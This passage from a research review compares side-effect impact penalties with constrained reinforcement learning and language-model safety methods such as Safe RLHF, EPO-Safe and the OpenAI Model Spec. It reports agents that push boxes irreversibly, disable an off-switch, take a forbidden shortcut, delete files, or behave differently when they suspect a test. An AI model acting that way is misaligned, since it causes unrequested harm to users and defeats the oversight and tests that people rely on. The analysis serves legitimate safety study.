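Wachi and colleagues list more than 80 references and Kushwaha and colleagues more than 120. Neither list includes the papers on relative reachability, AUP or future tasks, or Armstrong and Levinstein's paper on low impact. Wachi and colleagues' survey cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* once, to support the claim that safety is essential when people apply reinforcement learning to real problems. The survey doesn't indicate that the paper discusses side effects.

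The survey's scope explains part of the omission. Wachi and colleagues compare ways of writing a constraint, while researchers have usually written impact measures as penalties. But the survey also has a short section on constraints outside its main scheme. That section covers limits on variance, rules in formal logic, instructions in ordinary language, and Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return to a safe starting state. A limit on lost reachability would have fitted there, though side-effect researchers had given Wachi and colleagues little reason to think of one.

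Gu and colleagues begin with a much broader idea of safety. They collect five definitions, including Moldovan and Abbeel's reversibility requirement and one under which agents are safe if they "act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires". An alignment researcher could accept the latter as a description of the whole problem. But Gu and colleagues use the constrained MDP for their mathematics, in which the designer supplies the costs and no term corresponds to that broad definition.

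Kushwaha and colleagues discuss the connection most fully. They suggest combining learned rewards with safety constraints so that agents pursue the right objective safely, and they describe *AI Safety Gridworlds* and SafeLife as tests of side-effect avoidance. But their survey leaves out the methods that side-effect researchers built to pass those tests. They also propose five open problems for the field: avoiding all violations during learning, acting safely with incomplete information, and three problems involving several agents. None of the five concerns hazards that the designer has left out of the cost function.

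Four of the relative reachability paper's five authors also worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Survey authors therefore know some of this group's work, but they have taken up its benchmark more readily than its penalties.

The omission is less damning than it looks, because impact measures are a small subject compared with constrained reinforcement learning, and even a careful survey author might give them no more than a sentence. Surveys are also only one kind of paper. Ray and colleagues, for example, cited work on side effects and answered some of its arguments.

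### People who work in both fields

Dario Amodei is the clearest link between the two literatures. He was first author on the alignment paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and three years later he wrote the Safety Gym paper with Ray and Achiam. Achiam came from the safe reinforcement learning side, where he had been first author on the Constrained Policy Optimization paper.

John Schulman, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is a less obvious link between the two literatures. He led the work on PPO, the learning algorithm used in both PPO-Lagrangian and the SafeLife version of AUP. By 2020, the two fields were training agents with much the same software.

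Pieter Abbeel worked on both subjects for years. He and Moldovan wrote the 2012 paper about the rover that has to get home, and he was also an author of the Constrained Policy Optimization paper. He later helped write *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which takes a different approach to side effects. If an agent arrives in a room full of intact vases, people must have taken care not to break them, so the agent can infer that it should be careful too. This method needs neither a list of hazards nor a general penalty on impact.

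The two literatures are also connected through ETH Zurich. Lindner and colleagues thank Andreas Krause for his comments, and Krause co-wrote five of the safe reinforcement learning papers that Wachi and colleagues cite, including one on safe exploration in finite worlds. Lindner, who had criticized impact penalties, later worked with Krause on how agents can learn constraints, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*.

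### Why the citations are uneven

The evidence that different venues explain the limited citation between the two literatures is weak, because both have appeared at the same conferences. Some early work on impact did appear where few control engineers would look, such as on LessWrong or at a conference on AI and ethics. But in 2020 the NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted the future-task paper, the SafeLife version of AUP, and at least two of the constrained reinforcement learning papers in Wachi and colleagues' survey. IJCAI, a general AI conference, hosted the workshop where Krakovna and colleagues presented relative reachability in 2019, and it later published Wachi and colleagues' survey.

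The difference in benchmarks better explains why the two literatures rarely cite each other. Researchers tend to cite the methods they have to beat, and neither field's methods run easily on the other's benchmarks. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. This is simple in a room with 20 states, which has 400 pairs, but a SafeLife level has billions of states, so it has more than $10^{18}$ pairs. A simulated robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states.

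AUP removes this obstacle because it needs only a few learned value functions. But it still compares each action with doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues note that some environments have no do-nothing action. In the other direction, a constrained algorithm needs a cost signal, which SafeLife omits by design.

The two fields therefore also measure success differently. Krakovna and colleagues judge an agent by a score hidden from it, whereas a user of Safety Gym gives the agent the costs and checks whether it stays within the limit. An agent could do perfectly on either measure and badly on the other, so a good result in one field doesn't look like progress to researchers in the other.

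This difference is easy to miss when one field takes up a benchmark from the other. Gu and colleagues name *AI Safety Gridworlds* alongside Safety Gym as a benchmark with cost and reward functions well suited to its tasks. That description omits the main point of the side-effect tests, which is that the agent doesn't see the safety score.

Timing may also matter. Most papers on impact measures appeared within about three years, when constrained deep reinforcement learning was itself new. Survey authors who started work in the 2020s had hundreds of constrained algorithms to organise, and side-effect researchers had produced few results on robots or other tasks that these authors could not have overlooked. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with a handful of reference lists.

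### What the separation has cost

The clearest missed opportunity is in how researchers set the penalty weight. When Turner and colleagues trained agents in SafeLife, they raised the weight on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent was doing. They warn that the schedule must be chosen carefully, because an agent will stop acting if side effects are penalized too heavily before it has time to adapt. They were already using PPO, and they cited the paper that tests PPO-Lagrangian, which would have adjusted the weight according to the measured impact.

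Lindner and colleagues described the weight as a multiplier the following year, but they didn't suggest learning it during training. Overman and Bayati's method for adjusting the weight of an AUP-style penalty didn't appear until 2026. The delay matters less than it might seem, because a designer who borrowed the Lagrangian method in 2020 would still have had to decide how much impact to allow.

Where side-effect researchers did borrow, the older work gained something too. Turner and colleagues prove a result that supports Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy in terms of goals that nobody has specified. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and can be certain of getting back to its starting state $s_0$ within $k$ steps. Then for every reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1,

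$$V_R^*(s_0) - V_R^*(s) \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V_R^*$ is the most that the agent can expect to earn. The reason is simple. The agent can walk back first and then do whatever it could have done at the start, so it loses at most the reward from $k$ steps and the delay to everything after them.

With the discount factor of 0.97 from the SafeLife experiments, an agent three steps from home has lost at most 2.9 of a possible 33.3 points, whatever the designer's true goal is. This result holds without a list of hazards or auxiliary rewards. But it no longer applies once the agent has done something irreversible, which Turner and colleagues note is often unavoidable.

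## Language-model agents, where the two approaches meet

Researchers began using constraints to train language models in 2023, to make chatbots less harmful. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't act directly on its surroundings, so an impact penalty would have had little to measure. This changed when developers gave language models tools for running commands, editing files and sending emails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts long-horizon decisions with side effects first among the differences between such agents and models that give a single answer.

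### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

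Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and treated harm as a constraint. They believed they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Labellers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. They rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
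3. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model.
4. PPO adjusts the chatbot to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, while the Lagrangian method raises or lowers $\lambda$ according to the average cost.

The safety labels give the cost model a meaningful zero point. Rankings alone show which of two answers is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, training fits the cost $C(x,y)$ so that

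$$P(y \text{ is harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(x,y)}}$$

An answer with a cost of 0 is as likely to be harmful as harmless. At a cost of 2, the chance that the answer is harmful is 88%, and at a cost of −2 it is 12%.

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[ C(x,y) \right] + d \le 0$$

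Here $\theta$ is the chatbot's parameters, $R$ is the reward model's score, and the designer chooses $d$ to set how strict the limit is. Because costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. With $d = 0$, the limit allows an answer with a cost of 9, which is almost certainly harmful, if nine other answers each have a cost of −1.

The results are now mostly of historical interest, since the starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, and before the second and third they looked for new prompts that still drew harmful answers. On their own set of test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo score rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means that people would prefer the final model's answer to the starting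 model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Labellers also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%). Because they still disagreed on a third of safety judgements, the cost model learned from noisy labels.

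Safe RLHF put into practice Ray and colleagues' suggestion of learning costs from people, but it is much weaker evidence about side effects. The method covers only single-turn conversations, so the cost model scores text rather than what has happened to a user's files.

### Constrained training since 2023

Later researchers have kept the separate cost but changed how the limit works. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of these methods and introduces its own, LARA, which leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. Of the others it describes, HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for harmless answers to offset a very harmful one. SafeDPO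 (2025) trains for the constrained objective with supervised learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. Such a penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only to the excess, whereas the case against fixed weights is about penalties on every unit of cost. Take the earlier robot with two routes and a budget of 0.1 broken vases. With a penalty of 20 per unit above the budget, always taking the short route, which breaks 0.2 vases on average, is worth $10 - 20 \times 0.1 = 8$. Always taking the long route is worth 7, and an equal mixture is worth 8.5. The mixture is now the single best policy, as it is for any weight above 15. But the designer has to know this threshold, which changes with the reward.

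### Constraints in ordinary language

People usually state safety rules in words, such as "do not reveal private data". *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes that an agent should learn such rules from examples of good and bad behaviour. An algorithm infers a reward function and several cost functions from the examples, and a modified version of Constrained Policy Optimization then trains the agent while limiting those costs. A CVaR term guards against the worst outcomes when conditions change.

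The experiment is much simpler than the proposal. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid of rooms, which it knows by descriptions such as "You are in room (2, 1)", and has to avoid a danger zone. After 100 rounds of training, a second danger zone appears. The main agent's learned constraint is a table with one probability of danger for each of the 25 rooms and four directions, so it contains no sentences at all. Chua and colleagues also used a fixed penalty weight of 0.5. They then repeated the test with DistilBERT, a small language model:

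| Agent | Safe arrivals before the change | Violations per episode before | Safe arrivals after the change | Violations per episode after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, no constraint | 16% | 1.76 | 19% | 2.59 |
| Table, handwritten constraint | 21% | 1.10 | 21% | 1.86 |
| Table, learned constraint | 21% | 0.83 | 23% | 1.52 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 30% | 1.34 | 29% | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT, handwritten constraint | 90% | 0.08 | 90% | 0.04 |
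| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |

With the learned constraint, DistilBERT never entered a danger zone, but it reached the goal in only a fifth of episodes. With the handwritten constraint, it committed a few violations but reached the goal 90% of the time, a result most designers would probably prefer. The differences between the table-based agents are small compared with the variation between runs. The agents with a learned constraint received new examples that marked the second danger zone, so the test didn't show whether they could recognise an unfamiliar hazard.

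### Safety rules from one-bit warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, asks whether a language-model agent can work out safety rules when it learns only that something was dangerous. His method, EPO-Safe, doesn't change the model's parameters. It changes a short list of written rules in the model's instructions:

1. The model plans its actions for three episodes. Its only rule at first is to navigate to the target efficiently.
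2. The environment returns the visible reward and marks each dangerous step with a single bit, without an explanation.
3. The model compares the episodes, forms a hypothesis about what caused the warnings, and rewrites its rules.
4. The next round begins with the new rules and no other memory.

Gallego describes the aim as maximising reward subject to an expected total of zero warnings. This is a constrained problem from safe reinforcement learning, but his tests come from the alignment literature: five of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, each with a hidden score for safe performance. The table gives the median hidden score after three rounds, over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One comparison agent revised its rules using only the visible reward, and another kept its original prompt.

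| Gridworld | What triggers a warning | Safe path's score | EPO-Safe | Reward only | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off-switch | Pressing a button that disables interruption | 42 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut | 41 | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | Going round the track the wrong way | 20 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
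| Whisky and gold | Taking an item that makes later actions random | 44 | 44 | 44 | −4 |

In the box world, the model wrote after one round that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. When it received only a single bit for a whole episode, it reached the same final behaviour in the three gridworlds for which Gallego gives results, though sometimes a round later. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method matched the safe score in every run of three gridworlds. It was unreliable in the off-switch world, where scores ranged from 0 to 42, and one boat-race run still ended with 26 warnings.

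Gallego also wrote five office versions of the gridworlds. In one, an agent must migrate a database, either by altering its structure step by step or by replacing it all at once. Replacement earns 2 extra points but carries a hidden penalty of 10 for irreversible data loss. Both models avoided all warnings in all five office tasks by the final round with EPO-Safe, whereas each triggered five warnings in five database episodes with a fixed prompt.

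The method is less robust to false alarms than its average result suggests. Gallego reports an average loss of only 15% when half of all harmless steps also produce a warning, but in two environments the agent went back to the unsafe path at lower false-alarm rates. In the box world, the score fell from 43 to 35, the score for pushing the box straight into the corner, once a tenth of harmless steps produced warnings. In the absent-supervisor world, it fell from 41 to 17, the score for the forbidden shortcut, with false alarms on a fifth of harmless steps. Gallego expects missed warnings to be worse but did not test them.

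He also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe, but the evidence is mixed. The reward-only agent did get much worse in the boat race, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it was not trading safety for reward. In the whisky world and two of the office tasks, both models learned the safe behaviour from reward alone. The reward-only agent was also asked which episodes had triggered warnings, while its prompt contained the line "No safety warnings" even when the environment had detected danger. This made the comparison unfair, and the false reassurance may have caused some of the harm.

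EPO-Safe lets people raise an alarm instead of writing a rule. This is useful because a reviewer may recognise damage without being able to state a rule against it, but someone still has to notice the damage. The rules the model writes can also be narrower than the reason behind them. In the off-switch world, the model wrote that the button's square was a hazard but didn't mention interruption. That rule wouldn't stop it from disabling a different off-switch, whereas AUP's penalty on gains in ability is meant to discourage disabling off-switches in general.

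### Impact penalties and tests of unrequested changes

Overman and Bayati's AUP-style method extends impact penalties to language-model agents. Such penalties should work better in software than in a house, because a developer can copy a virtual machine, let one copy run without the agent, and compare the two afterwards. This gives an inaction baseline without a learned model of the world. Copying doesn't work for a sent email or a database that other people are using, because the effects depend on what those people do, and the developer can't copy them.

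A raw comparison of files also leaves the old problem of deciding which differences matter. Installing a program may change thousands of files harmlessly, while changing one line in a settings file can shut down a company's website.

Testing whether a language-model agent avoids named hazards, such as deleting data, is different from testing whether it leaves alone whatever the task didn't require it to touch. According to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, for example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses how the model avoids "data-destructive actions" but does not clearly evaluate whether the model stays within an agreed scope of autonomy.

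Qi and colleagues recommend judging agents by their conduct during a task as well as the result, and one of their measures is how often an agent violates constraints. In their agent design, people supply the constraints along with the goal, so if an agent reorganised a folder nobody had mentioned, this measure wouldn't count it as a violation unless someone had written a rule against it. Their design also includes a world model for forecasting consequences and testing alternatives. An inaction baseline needs such a model when developers can't copy the environment.

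### What OpenAI's guidelines say about side effects

Some developers now describe in ordinary language how an agent should treat its surroundings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a modern version of the vase example, in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice when an action depends on an assumption about what the user meant, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also wants the assistant to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

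These instructions contain several ideas from the impact literature, without the formulas. Irreversible actions call for more caution but remain permissible, as they would under an impact penalty. When two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, the assistant should default to inaction. That is usually sensible, but like an inaction baseline in a moving car, it can cause harm when something is already under way. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the database unusable.

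OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values in the new version is harm minimisation, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This value is broader than a list of hazards, but it covers only effects that the model can foresee.

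Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level, where a user or developer can explicitly override it. This is like letting users lower the weight on an impact penalty. The change makes sense for someone who wants an old disk wiped, but less sense when the side effects fall on other people, who are then protected only by the remaining higher-level rules. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he cites an AI model's analysis that it makes no practical difference.

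OpenAI also added a root-level rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. Without such a rule, a model might delete files because it wrongly believed they were fake. The rule also matters for measurement, because a benchmark will overstate the damage a model does in real use if the model is careless only when it suspects a test, and understate it if the model is careful only then.

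### Whether common sense can replace a general penalty

A language model has a great deal of information about what people value, which impact measures always lacked. Its training text covers vases and jam jars, and poison and oxygen, so it can draw distinctions that the earlier penalties missed. Written norms and common sense therefore seem better than a general penalty as a starting point for deciding which changes matter.

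A language model may know what matters and still not act on it. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Gallego's box world also gives some evidence of this problem. The task description included the rule that the models could push the box but not pull it, so they could have worked out that pushing it into the corner was permanent. Without warnings, both models usually pushed it there to save two steps. In the very similar box world of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the longer path without needing a warning.

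This comparison isn't decisive. The agent was asked to be efficient, and a person playing a puzzle game wouldn't worry about a box either. The database task is also weak evidence, because the agent was told that replacement was faster but not that it would lose data. An agent can't use common sense to protect something it has no reason to think is at risk. A reachability penalty might protect it, but only with an accurate model of what the action does.

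A better test would give the same agent ordinary jobs on disposable copies of a realistic computer system. The agent would run with the task alone, with a written norm about side effects, with an impact penalty, and with both. The system would contain a folder of family photographs, whose value is obvious from common sense, and a file that other programs depend on but that has a meaningless name. Some jobs would require large permanent changes that the user wants.

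If written norms have made general penalties unnecessary, the agent given only the norm should spare the photographs, check what depends on the obscure file before changing it, and still complete the large jobs. If the penalty protects the obscure file when the norm doesn't, the penalty is still useful. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with a strong reward for speed, and again after further reinforcement learning on tasks whose reward ignores side effects, because the agent may stop following the norm in either case.
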